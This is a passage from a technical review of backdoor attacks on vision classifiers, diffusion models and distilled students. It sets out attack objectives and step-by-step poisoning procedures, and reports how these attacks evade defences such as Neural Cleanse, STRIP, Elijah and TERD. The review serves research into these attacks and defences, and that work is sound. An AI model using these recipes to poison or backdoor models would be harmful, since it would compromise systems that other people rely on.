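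The main difference from an adversarial generator is that the attacker also updates the classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues' generator can only exploit responses that the classifier already has. In joint training, the generator moves towards patterns that the classifier can easily learn, while the classifier learns to respond to the generator's current output. The final trigger may therefore have no effect on a benign model, and a high success rate is not evidence of a weakness in ordinary classifiers.

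Nguyen and Tran cite no work on adversarial generators, so the similarity may come from the common use of networks that turn one image into another, as with WaNet and its adversarial counterpart.

### A trigger that works on one picture only

A generator that receives the picture can still ignore it and output the same pattern every time. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran add a diversity loss, computed on pairs of different pictures $x$ and $x'$:

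$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert G_\phi(x)-G_\phi(x')\rVert}.$$

It becomes large when two different pictures get nearly the same trigger. They also want a trigger made for one picture to fail on any other. Write $T(x;x')$ for picture $x$ carrying the trigger made for $x'$. For each training picture, the attacker picks one of three treatments at random:

$$(x,y)\to\begin{cases}(T(x;x),\;t)&\text{with probability }0.1\\(T(x;x'),\;y)&\text{with probability }0.1\\(x,\;y)&\text{with probability }0.8\end{cases}$$

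The middle line is the cross-trigger mode. It keeps the correct label on a picture with a mismatched trigger, so the classifier has to learn whether picture and trigger belong together. The same test on new pictures measures how well this worked:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
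| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Traffic signs | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, a mismatched trigger still cost 6.5 points of accuracy, so the separation was good but incomplete.

Nguyen and Tran also removed each part in turn on CIFAR-10. Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every picture the same pattern. The classifier then had to assign both the true label and the target label to identical inputs, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance level. Without the cross-trigger mode, the attack succeeded as often as before, but accuracy with mismatched triggers fell to about 10%. The diversity loss was still in place, so triggers with different pixels may have the same effect inside the network. Neural Cleanse detected this version with an anomaly score of 9.43, against a threshold of 2.

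The complete attack evaded Neural Cleanse on all three datasets. It also evaded STRIP, because blending in another picture breaks the match between picture and trigger. Fine-Pruning never produced a model much more accurate on clean pictures than on the attacker's task. Mode connectivity, a defence that builds a new model on a path between two tampered ones, did little better. Even with 2,500 clean pictures for the repair, the backdoor's error rate exceeded the clean error rate by at most 20 percentage points.

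Blurring did not stop the attack either. A five-by-five blur cut clean accuracy to 35.2% but left the success rate at 99.7%. That success rate could overstate the trigger's effect, because a damaged classifier might give the target label to blurred pictures with or without a trigger. A version of the attack in which the trigger shifts each class to the next one avoids this problem. After a three-by-three blur, that model recognised 68.4% of clean pictures and gave the attacker's label to 66.6% of triggered ones, so the trigger survives a moderate blur.

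### LIRA's joint objective

Doan and colleagues point out that most earlier backdoor attackers chose the trigger function by hand and only then poisoned the model. Their attack, LIRA, learns both together and keeps the trigger faint. With $T_\phi(x)=x+G_\phi(x)$, and $\eta(y)$ for the label that the attacker wants for pictures of class $y$, the *LIRA* objective is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\theta}\;&\sum_i \alpha\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\beta\,L\big(f_\theta(T_{\phi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),\,\eta(y_i)\big)\\ \text{where}\;\;&\phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T_\phi(x_i)),\,\eta(y_i)\big),\quad \lVert G_\phi(x)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.\end{aligned}$$

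The upper line is the usual backdoor problem, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for clean accuracy and attack success. When $\eta(y)$ is always $t$, the lower line finds the best generator for a given classifier, which is the problem Poursaeed and colleagues solved. LIRA thus places an adversarial attack inside backdoor training.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new generator after every change to the classifier. LIRA alternates between the two instead:

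1. Hold the classifier fixed, and update the generator so that triggered pictures are more likely to get the attacker's label.
2. Hold the generator fixed, and update the classifier on clean and triggered pictures.
3. Repeat both steps for a set number of rounds.
4. Freeze the generator and continue training the classifier alone.

The last step also appears in *attack.LIRA*, an implementation in BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks. This step lets the classifier learn the version of the trigger that the attacker will use, because until then the trigger changes with each update to the generator.

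Doan and colleagues report that their attack, LIRA, achieves success rates of 100% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and that it passes existing defences and human inspection. LIRA's triggers may differ from picture to picture, but its objective has no cross-trigger term to prevent one picture's trigger from working on another.

### Triggers from hidden messages

A generator can produce triggers that depend on the picture without adversarial training. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, took their generator from steganography. They train an encoder to hide a short string, such as the name of the target class, in a picture, and a decoder to read the string back. Training rewards the encoder for keeping the string readable and the visible change small. It uses no classifier, so nothing in it pushes the noise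 to resemble the target class.

The attacker runs pictures through the encoder, relabels them and adds them to the victim's training data. The victim's network then learns to associate traces of the message with the target label. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities. A benign model produced the target label at most 0.1% of the time, so nearly all of the success came from poisoning. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for a success rate above 95%.

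Although the network was never trained to reject mismatched triggers, a trigger made for one ImageNet picture worked on another only 23.3% of the time. On faces, mismatched triggers worked 98.1% of the time. The suggested explanation is that faces are so similar that a trigger made for one suits the others. An attacker may therefore still be able to reuse a trigger that was made for a specific picture.

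The attack withstood many of the same defences as the input-aware attack. After 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were removed, its success rate was still above 95%, while those of a patch and a faintly blended patch had collapsed. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues gave high outlier scores to clean pictures. An attack can evidently evade these defences without an adversarial search.

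The word "invisible" overstates how hard the triggers are to see. The average distortion on ImageNet corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels per pixel value, with single values changing by 83. Liu and colleagues measured about the same typical change for AdvDoor, whose triggers people often noticed.

### A trigger for each of a thousand classes

An attacker who can only supply data cannot train the victim's classifier along with the generator, so the attacker has to train the generator against a surrogate classifier. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, did this to plant triggers for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. They call the result a universal backdoor, meaning the attacker can choose any class as the target. Each trigger is also a targeted universal perturbation, since the attacker adds the same pattern to every picture.

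Poisoning hundreds of pictures for every class would alter too much of the dataset. Lin and colleagues therefore try to make the triggers for similar classes reinforce one another:

1. Run pictures through a downloaded classifier and summarise each class as a code of 50 zeros and ones.
2. Connect two classes if their codes differ in fewer than five places. The connection has weight $0.1^{d/5}$, where $d$ is the number of differences, so it falls from 0.63 for one difference to 0.16 for four.
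3. Feed these connections to a graph convolutional network, which computes the output for each class partly from its neighbours. The output is one trigger per class.
4. Train this generator to lower the downloaded classifier's loss for each target class, with a penalty if the triggers become too visible.
5. Add the triggers to a few pictures and relabel them.

The visibility penalty applies when the peak signal-to-noise ratio falls below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 levels per pixel value. The ratio is logarithmic, and higher values mean fainter changes. Triggers from Univ, the earlier attack used for comparison, had a ratio of about 19 decibels, or a typical change of 28 levels.

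| Poisoned pictures per class | Share of the dataset | Univ | *IU* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 8 | 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 0.86% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.3% alongside poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but in the detailed results the attack reaches 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. Accuracy on clean pictures did not change noticeably. *IU* has a large advantage over Univ only when the attacker poisons very few pictures, though its triggers are much fainter.

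The connections between classes mattered most for faint triggers. At 30 decibels, removing all these connections cut the attack's success rate from 91.3% to 15.1%. With stronger triggers, at 26 decibels, the rate fell only from 93.1% to 83.9%. On CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes to connect, the success rate was 23.3% with 0.16% of the data poisoned, even though that is about eight images per class.

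Lin and colleagues also derive a lower bound on success. For a trigger aimed at one class, they calculate how much it raises that class's score relative to each of the others, using the average change in the network's features. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of these gains, and $K$ for the number of classes, the bound is

$$\text{success rate}\;\ge\;1-(K-1)\,e^{-\frac12(\mu/\sigma)^2}.$$

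They report a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of 6.19 for the setting that reached a 91.3% success rate. With 1,000 classes, the formula would predict more than 99.99%. Some classes may have had much lower ratios, which could explain part of the gap, but the derivation also ignores the lead that an image's true class has before the attacker adds the trigger. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing triggers than for predicting their success rates.

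The victim and the surrogate were both ResNet-18s in the main tests, and Lin and colleagues report no test of the triggers on a benign model. Part of the 72.0% could therefore be an ordinary adversarial effect. Poisoning seems to matter a great deal on a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, where success rose from 5.1% with two poisoned pictures per class to 75.4% with eight.

Three methods for removing backdoors lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 points. Detectors of triggered inputs also did poorly, but some of their scores were well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. STRIP scored 0.31 at the lowest poisoning rate, so it usually ranked clean pictures as more suspicious than triggered ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking and detect some of the triggered pictures.

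### Poisoning a condensed dataset

Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one, often 50 pictures per class, to save storage and training time. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SNEAKDOOR*, consider a malicious provider who condenses a dataset and shares the result. The victim never sees the poisoned pictures, only synthetic ones made partly from them. The provider proceeds as follows:

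1. Condense the clean data and train a surrogate classifier on the result.
2. Find the pair of classes that the surrogate confuses most often, and make them the source and the target.
3. Train a generator to push source-class pictures into the target class, using $\tilde x=x+\alpha G_\phi(x)$ with $\lVert G_\phi(x)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$.
4. Relabel the altered pictures, add some of them to the target class and condense that class again.

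The generator's update leaves the surrogate unchanged, so the third step is essentially the attack of Poursaeed and colleagues, restricted to one source class. Choosing an easily confused pair helps to hide the poison. Suppose that source-class pictures lie at most $\delta$ from the target class in the surrogate's feature space, and that a change of size $r$ in a picture moves its features by at most $\Lambda r$. If a share $\rho$ of the pictures in the target class is poisoned, the average distance from the clean class is at most

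$$\rho\,(\Lambda\alpha\varepsilon+\delta).$$

The drawback is that the attacker cannot freely choose the pair of source and target classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the attacker needs a specific pair, such as a stop sign misclassified as a speed-limit sign.

Across five datasets and four condensation methods, the attack's success rate ranged from 97.3% to 100%. These results required many poisoned pictures, half as many as the target class originally contained. With a tenth as many, the success rate on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, fell from 97.3% to 88.1% with one condensation method and from 99.2% to 50.7% with another. The attack usually carried over when the victim trained a different network. The success rate was at least 90% in 21 of 27 combinations, excluding those using the condensation method that produced the poorest data.

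Yang and colleagues don't report how often the trigger works on a model trained on clean condensed data. The rate could be considerable, because they trained the generator to fool such a model. The fall to 50.7% suggests that poisoning accounts for about half or more of the success with that condensation method.

The generator mainly improved concealment. On CIFAR-10, a fixed pattern succeeded 98.8% of the time and the generated triggers 98.9%, but structural similarity to the original pictures rose from 0.08 to 0.66. The reported signal-to-noise ratios, such as 73.9 decibels on CIFAR-10, look implausibly high. That figure would mean a typical change of 0.05 of one pixel level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The figure would make sense if the calculation used pixel values between 0 and 1 but a maximum of 255. The typical change would then be about 13 levels, which fits the structural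 similarity better. The triggers would still be fainter than those of the earlier attacks, since Yang and colleagues measured all of them the same way.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the poisoned models. A defence called PDB, which plants a protective backdoor of its own, usually stopped the attack but ruined the model's accuracy. Its best result was on STL-10, where it cut the attack's success rate from 97.3% to 4.3% while accuracy on clean images fell from 59.8% to 47.2%.

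## Universal perturbations as triggers for diffusion models

AdvDoor and similar attacks use perturbations that already push pictures towards one of the victim model's classes. A diffusion model generates pictures instead of classifying them, so it has no such classes. In *UIBDiffusion* (2025), Han, Zhao and colleagues nevertheless computed a universal perturbation against an image classifier and used it as the backdoor trigger for a diffusion model.

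### How a diffusion model carries a backdoor

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the trainer mixes a picture $x$ with Gaussian noise $n$:

$$x_s=\sqrt{a_s}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_s}\,n.$$

As the step $s$ increases to about 1,000, $a_s$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The network receives the mixture and predicts $n$. To generate a picture, the user starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger to the starting noise produces a picture chosen by the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of noise samples with the trigger that turn into this picture.

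Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, introduced the first such attack, BadDiffusion, which appeared at a conference in 2023. The attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model and publishes the result. For the poisoned samples, the attacker changes the mixture to

$$x'_s=\sqrt{a_s}\,x^*+(1-\sqrt{a_s})\,r+\sqrt{1-a_s}\,n,$$

where $x^*$ is the attacker's chosen picture and $r$ is a training picture with the trigger on it. As $s$ grows, $x^*$ fades and $r$ takes its place. The attacker also changes what the network must predict, so that it learns to remove $r$ along with the noise and arrive at $x^*$.

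The triggers were a grey box or a stop sign on CIFAR-10 and a pair of eyeglasses on photographs of faces, all plainly visible. When the trigger was the grey box and the target picture was a hat, the structural similarity between the output and the hat was 0.31 with 5% of the data poisoned, 0.97 with 10% and 1.00 with 20%. Pictures generated from clean noise did not get worse. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), fell from 14.8 before the attack to about 9.

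Chou and colleagues also found, by accident, a defence that takes little compute. The user clips the model's current estimate of the finished picture to the valid range of pixel values at every step. With 10% of the data poisoned, this cut the similarity to the hat from 0.97 to 0.28 and left the FID unchanged. Other researchers later built trigger-inversion defences for diffusion models, and two of these, Elijah and TERD, work well against box and stop-sign triggers. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a trigger without an obvious shape.

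### Computing and planting the perturbation

Han and colleagues adapted a 2020 method that computes a single warp and a single additive pattern together. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Feed random numbers $z$ to a generator $G_\phi$, which outputs a warping field $M$ and an additive pattern $v$.
2. Scale both to their budgets.
3. Warp a picture, add $v$, and run an ordinary image classifier on the result.
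4. Update the generator to move the classifier's answer away from the one it gave for the clean picture.
5. After many rounds, discard the warp and keep $v$ as the trigger.

With $W$ for the warping operation, the generator solves

$$\max_{\phi}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(W(x_i,M)+v),\,F_\theta(x_i)\big),\qquad (M,v)=G_\phi(z),\quad \lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

This search is untargeted and uses neither the hat nor the diffusion model. Unlike the trigger in AdvDoor, the perturbation therefore does not by itself push the output towards the attacker's target.

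The attacker then adds $v$ to training pictures and fine-tunes a downloaded model on them for 50 passes through the data. Han and colleagues did this with VillanDiffusion, which extends BadDiffusion to more kinds of diffusion model and more samplers. A sampler is the rule for removing noise during generation, and fast ones need only 20 to 50 steps.

### Reported success and a conflicting rerun

Han and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with the standard kind of diffusion model (DDPM) and 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion's visible trigger. It also reached 100% with each of eleven samplers. The 2024 preprint of *UIBDiffusion* reports 100% success on 256-by-256-pixel face photographs with 20% of the data poisoned. Clean pictures kept their quality unless the poisoning was heavy. With a shoe as the chosen picture, the FID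 (lower is better) was 20.3 without poisoning, 19.1 with 5% poisoned and 38.0 with 90% poisoned.

The attack did much worse on score-based models, a type of diffusion model that learns which direction makes a noisy picture more probable. It succeeded 12% of the time with half the data poisoned and 82% of the time with 98% poisoned, by which point the FID had risen from 24 to 73. This weakens the claim that one trigger works on all diffusion models.

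Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, reran the attack on CIFAR-10 for comparison with their own, which computes its trigger on a diffusion model. Han and colleagues' detailed results give structural similarity to the chosen picture, and Truong and Le's give success rates:

| Share of data poisoned | VillanDiffusion, similarity (Han and colleagues) | *UIBDiffusion*, similarity (Han and colleagues) | VillanDiffusion, success (Truong and Le) | *UIBDiffusion*, success (Truong and Le) | *TooBad*, success (Truong and Le) |
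|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 3% | 0.02 | 0.99 | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

In the rerun, the universal perturbation did worse than a visible stop sign. Truong and Le stood to benefit if the competing trigger did badly, but they say they generated it with Han and colleagues' published settings. Han and colleagues' own figures are also hard to reconcile, since they report a similarity of 0.99 but a success rate of 56% for VillanDiffusion with 5% of the data poisoned. The trigger's strength may explain the weak result in the rerun. In the preprint, raising the strength brought the success rate to 100% with only 2% of the data poisoned, though not all the resulting pictures were good.

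The defence Elijah detected none of Han and colleagues' poisoned models, at poisoning rates from 5% to 90%, and the backdoor still worked every time after Elijah tried to remove it. Another defence, TERD, detected none of the triggered noise. Truong and Le confirmed both results and found that PureDiffusion, their newer inversion method from *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), also failed. Han and colleagues' main tests do not include the clipping defence.

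### Does the trigger need to be adversarial?

Han and colleagues say they use a universal perturbation because it works across images and models, shifts the input distribution as earlier triggers do, and has no clear pattern for a defender to reconstruct.

Making one perturbation work across images and models is hard when attacking untouched classifiers, because they never trained on it. A backdoor attacker trains every victim model to respond to the trigger, so any fixed pattern can do this. VillanDiffusion, for example, had already planted visible triggers in several kinds of diffusion model. Han and colleagues found that perturbations computed on two different classifiers both gave 100% success, but this would also be expected if the classifier hardly mattered.

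The shift does not depend on adversarial origin either. Gaussian noise varies equally in every direction, and adding $v$ only moves its average by the Euclidean length $\lVert v\rVert_2$. How well any method could separate triggered noise from clean noise therefore depends on that length alone, and a random pattern of the same length is just as distinguishable. The length also limits the attack. If triggered noise produces the attacker's picture with probability $p$, clean noise must produce it with probability at least

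$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert v\rVert_2\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Han and colleagues measured a length of 1.80 for their CIFAR-10 trigger, compared with 6.21 for earlier ones. At a success rate of 99%, a trigger that short would make the model produce the hat from at least 70% of clean noise samples, which is incompatible with the good image quality they report. If they measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model used −1 to 1, the true length would be 3.6 and the minimum would fall to 10%, which is still high. The trigger in the starting noise was therefore probably stronger than the one they measured. In the preprint, an unpoisoned DDPM also turned triggered noise into black pictures, which is surprising if the change was so faint.

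A universal perturbation lacks a clear pattern, but random noise has even less structure. An ablation by Truong and Le suggests that their trigger defeats trigger inversion because it is small. They cap each value in the trigger and limit how many values may change. With both constraints, PureDiffusion never detected the backdoor. Its detection accuracy was 20% without the limit on the number of values and 100% without the cap. Truong and Le optimised the trigger in all three versions, so optimisation alone did not hide the backdoor.

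None of the three reasons requires the perturbation to fool a classifier. An adversarial pattern could still be easier to learn than a random one of the same length, because a network that removes noise from photographs may respond to some of the same features as a classifier. Phan and colleagues found such an advantage in heavily compressed classifiers and almost none in larger ones.

Han and colleagues did not test this with ordinary noise of the same size. Their experiment with random noise added it on top of the trigger, to see whether the backdoor survived, which it did. They also compared their trigger with two other adversarial ones:

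| Trigger | Attack success rate | Similarity to the chosen picture | FID of clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 43.75% | 0.62 | 20.9 |
| The 2020 method, including its warp | 0% | 0.19 | 41.9 |
| *UIBDiffusion* | 100% | 1.00 | 19.8 |

Fooling a classifier is evidently not enough to make a perturbation a good trigger. Han and colleagues attribute the original perturbation's weakness to a smaller shift in the noise. If they are right, length explains the difference, and a longer random pattern might have worked as well. They do not report the lengths of the two alternatives. The 43.75% figure is exactly 7 out of 16, so it may come from very few pictures.

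A simple control would be to shuffle the values of $v$ among the pixels once and use that same shuffled pattern throughout training and testing. The shuffled pattern would have the same cap and length as $v$, but it should lose most of its effect on classifiers. The result shows that a universal perturbation can serve as a trigger for a diffusion model, but without such a test it is unclear whether the classifier did more than supply faint noise.

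Later work shows that diffusion models can learn patterns in noise that nobody designed to fool a network. In *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) trained models with noise from flawed random-number generators. To rule out help from the pictures, they replaced them with random values. With such values and proper noise, the lowest achievable prediction error is 0.184. Models trained on the flawed noise got below this limit, but their error was above it when they were tested on proper noise. In experiments with real pictures, shuffling the flawed noise removed most of the advantage, so the models had learned the order of the values. This makes it more plausible that an ordinary fixed pattern would work as a trigger. But they did not compare adversarial patterns with random ones, and their shuffling destroyed the regularity, whereas a trigger shuffled once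 and then reused would still be the same in every sample.

### Searching against the diffusion model itself

The trigger in *TooBad* has a clearer claim to benefit from adversarial search, because the attacker optimises it on a clean diffusion model and towards the chosen picture. Write $D_s(n)$ for what the clean model has produced from starting noise $n$ when it reaches step $s$. The attacker solves

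$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,n}\Big\lVert \sqrt{a_s}\,x^*+\sqrt{1-a_s}\,n-D_s(n+v)\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

with every value of $v$ between −0.15 and 0.15 and at most a fifth of them different from zero. The first two terms are the chosen picture with the amount of noise proper to step $s$. The search, which uses PGD, thus looks for a trigger that already steers the clean model towards that picture, so that fine-tuning has less left to change. It takes about five minutes, compared with two hours for the fine-tuning.

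With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 68% of the time, while both competitors failed completely. With 5% poisoned, it came close to 100% after only three to five passes through the data. Truong and Le don't compare their trigger with a random one under the same constraints. Its length can reach 3.7, about twice what Han and colleagues measured for theirs, so some of the advantage over *UIBDiffusion* may come from the trigger's greater strength. By the limit above, a success rate of 98% at that length would also make at least 5% of clean noise samples produce the chosen picture. Truong and Le report good FID scores but not how often this happened.

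In June 2024, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) proposed optimising triggers directly within the diffusion process and making them imperceptible. It predates both *TooBad*, which is presented as the first attack to optimise triggers this way, and the attack that Han and colleagues call the first imperceptible backdoor for diffusion models. Much as in LIRA, the attacker alternates between updating the trigger and updating the model. The trigger update adjusts a perturbation of capped magnitude so that the current model produces the chosen picture, using a fast sampler to keep the gradients manageable. The model update trains on clean and triggered samples. Li, Ma and Cheng also extended the method to image editing, where a generator hides a different trigger in each picture that the user wants to edit.

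An attacker can also search for a better trigger after planting the backdoor. Truong and Le (2025) use PureDiffusion's inversion method to refine an existing trigger on the poisoned model, which raised the success rate of earlier attacks to nearly 100% with up to 20 times less training. Among other recent attacks, *Parasite* (2025) hides the trigger with steganography, and *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) hides it in the artistic style of an input picture and evaded existing detectors.

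## Testing triggers on models that were never poisoned

A trigger found by searching against a benign model may achieve a high attack success rate with little help from the backdoor. A researcher can check this by comparing the trigger's success rates on the backdoored model and a benign one. In their designers' tests, the checkerboard and hidden-message triggers had little effect on benign models. *IU*, *SNEAKDOOR* and the video-patch paper report no such test.

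Suppose two attackers each report a 95% success rate on their poisoned models. On a model that was never poisoned, one trigger works 80% of the time and the other 10%. Poisoning therefore raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in the first case and 85 in the second. Someone who saw only the 95% figures would think the two backdoors were equally strong.

*CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) makes the usual distinction between adversarial and backdoor attacks, based on whether the attacker alters the model. This distinction does not settle cases where an attacker plants a backdoor with a universal perturbation as its trigger. Such an attack combines the two, and only a measurement can show how much each contributes.

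### Why distillation needs this control

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, made this measurement for attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns from a larger teacher. The student $g_\omega$ learns partly from the true labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities for every class. In the standard version, it minimises

$$(1-a)\,L\big(g_\omega(x),y\big)+a\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}^{\tau}(x)\big).$$

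The KL term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $a$ sets the weight of this term. A higher temperature $\tau$ evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the classes to which the teacher assigns low probability.

The attacker publishes a poisoned teacher, which the victim downloads and distils into a student using clean pictures. The student never sees the trigger during training, so it usually doesn't learn the backdoor. *INK* (2023) tested four ordinary backdoor attacks, and all four mostly failed after distillation. Later attackers therefore optimised their triggers. But a universal perturbation often fools several different networks, so a trigger optimised like one may work on a student that inherited nothing from the teacher.

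### Weak triggers

Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if it hardly changes how often a benign model predicts the target class:

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[F_\theta(T(x))=t\big]\le p_0+\kappa,\qquad p_0=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[F_\theta(x)=t\big].$$

Here $\theta$ belongs to the benign model, $p_0$ is how often that model predicts the target class on clean pictures, and $\kappa$ is a small margin, typically 0.1. In the example above, the trigger that works 10% of the time on a benign model is weak, and the one that works 80% of the time is not. On CIFAR-10, $p_0$ is about 10% because it includes pictures that really belong to the target class, so no trigger can raise the rate by more than about 90 points.

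Wang and Zhao applied this test to ADBA, a 2021 attack by Ge and colleagues. The ADBA attacker trains the teacher together with a stand-in student to adapt the backdoor to distillation, and optimises the trigger as part of the process. ADBA's code is not public, so Wang and Zhao rebuilt it. They limited the trigger to about 8 levels out of 255, much less than the original tests allowed. The table compares ADBA with their own attack, BackWeak, using standard distillation. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes.

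| Attack and data | Trigger on benign teacher | Trigger on benign student | Trigger on poisoned teacher | Trigger on that teacher's student | Teacher's clean accuracy, benign → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% → 73.8% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9% | 3.7% | 99.97% | 97.5% | 90.6% → 88.0% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 90.1% | 62.0% | 74.1% → 27.3% |
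| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 99.9% | 81.4% | 74.1% → 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked about as well without any poisoning as with it. In six of nine combinations of student network and distillation method, the trigger worked less often on the poisoned teacher's student than on a benign one. An attacker could have skipped the poisoning and kept the teacher's accuracy.

Confirming a backdoor requires comparing clean and triggered pictures on the poisoned model, as well as testing the trigger on benign models. On ImageNet-50, the trigger did almost nothing to benign models, as expected of a genuine backdoor, but it raised the poisoned teacher's rate of target predictions by only 17.6 points. This implies that the teacher already gave the target label to about 73% of clean pictures, which also explains its 27.3% accuracy. The tight limit on the trigger may have contributed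 to the teacher's poor performance on clean pictures.

Wang and Zhao also varied the penalty that keeps ADBA's trigger small. As the penalty grew, the trigger's effect on the benign CIFAR-10 teacher fell from 85 points to 71, 55 and finally 0, and the attack's success rate on the poisoned teacher's student fell from 91.6% to 86.2%, 76.2% and 6.7%. They conclude that ADBA depends heavily on the trigger's adversarial strength. The result at the largest penalty is weaker evidence for this, because the attack also failed on the poisoned teacher, succeeding only 8.1% of the time. The penalty may have left too little of the trigger for the teacher to learn.

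### SCAR and the hidden perturbation

In *SCAR*, an attack presented by Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, the teacher classifies triggered pictures correctly and only its students misclassify them. A platform that checks the teacher for backdoors would then find nothing. Write $\omega(\theta)$ for the parameters of a student distilled from teacher $\theta$. The attacker solves

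$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\sum_i\;&L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\alpha L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),y_i\big)\\&+\beta L\big(g_{\omega(\theta)}(x_i),y_i\big)+\gamma L\big(g_{\omega(\theta)}(T(x_i)),t\big).\end{aligned}$$

The upper line makes the teacher accurate with and without the trigger, while the lower line makes the student accurate on clean pictures but wrong on triggered ones. Each teacher update has to account for its effect on a distilled student, and Chen and colleagues estimate that effect by simulating part of the distillation.

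They compute the trigger beforehand, on a benign teacher $\hat f$ and a benign student $\hat g$ distilled from it:

$$\min_{\lVert v\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_i L\big(\hat f(x_i+v),t\big)+L\big(\hat g(x_i+v),t\big).$$

This is the search for a targeted universal perturbation, run on two models at once. On CIFAR-10, the finished trigger worked 1.5% of the time on the poisoned teacher, and 99.9%, 99.0% and 86.3% of the time on three students trained by standard distillation. When Chen and colleagues used a white corner patch instead, the success rate on those students fell to between 1% and 2%. They suggest that the optimisation is unstable and needs a good starting point.

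Wang and Zhao offer another explanation, which is that the benign student is already vulnerable to the trigger and the elaborate training only makes the teacher resistant to it. If that resistance does not transfer to the student, the student stays as vulnerable as an ordinary network. On this account, a white patch fails as a trigger because it does not affect ordinary networks.

Chen and colleagues' results lack a usable control. They list a success rate of exactly 0 for every benign model. These zeros look like placeholders, because a benign network with 90% accuracy would mislabel at least a few pictures from other classes as the target class even without a trigger.

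The full attack takes about 20 hours on one graphics processor, so Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version without the simulated student. They computed the trigger in the same way and then trained a teacher to classify triggered pictures correctly:

| Trigger budget | Rise in target predictions on the benign teacher | Success on the trained teacher | Success on its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
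| 16/255 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24/255 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32/255 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

The attack worked on more than half of the pictures only when the trigger's effect on a benign model was close to the maximum possible. With a weak trigger, the attack's success rate on the student models was about 2%.

These results show that a strong perturbation and a resistant teacher can produce most of what SCAR reports, but not that the full attack plants nothing. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated student from their attack, success fell from 99.0% to 51.6% on one student and from 86.3% to 31.4% on another. The simulation therefore adds something, perhaps by keeping the teacher's resistance from reaching the student. In the simplified version, some resistance apparently did reach the student. At a budget of 16/255, the trigger should have worked on about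 77% of pictures on the benign teacher, but it worked on only 32.5% on the student. Testing the full attack's trigger on benign students would show how much the simulation contributes.

### Planting a weak trigger by gentle fine-tuning

BackWeak is Wang and Zhao's attempt to pass a backdoor to students without a strong trigger or a simulated student. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train a benign teacher.
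2. Search for a perturbation of at most 8 levels that raises the probability of the target class. Whenever it works on more than 5% of pictures from other classes, stop strengthening it and only reduce the misclassifications it causes.
3. Add the trigger to 30% of the training pictures, randomly flipping and cropping the trigger each time, and relabel them.
4. Fine-tune the teacher on this data with the final layer frozen and a learning rate 100 times smaller than in the original training.

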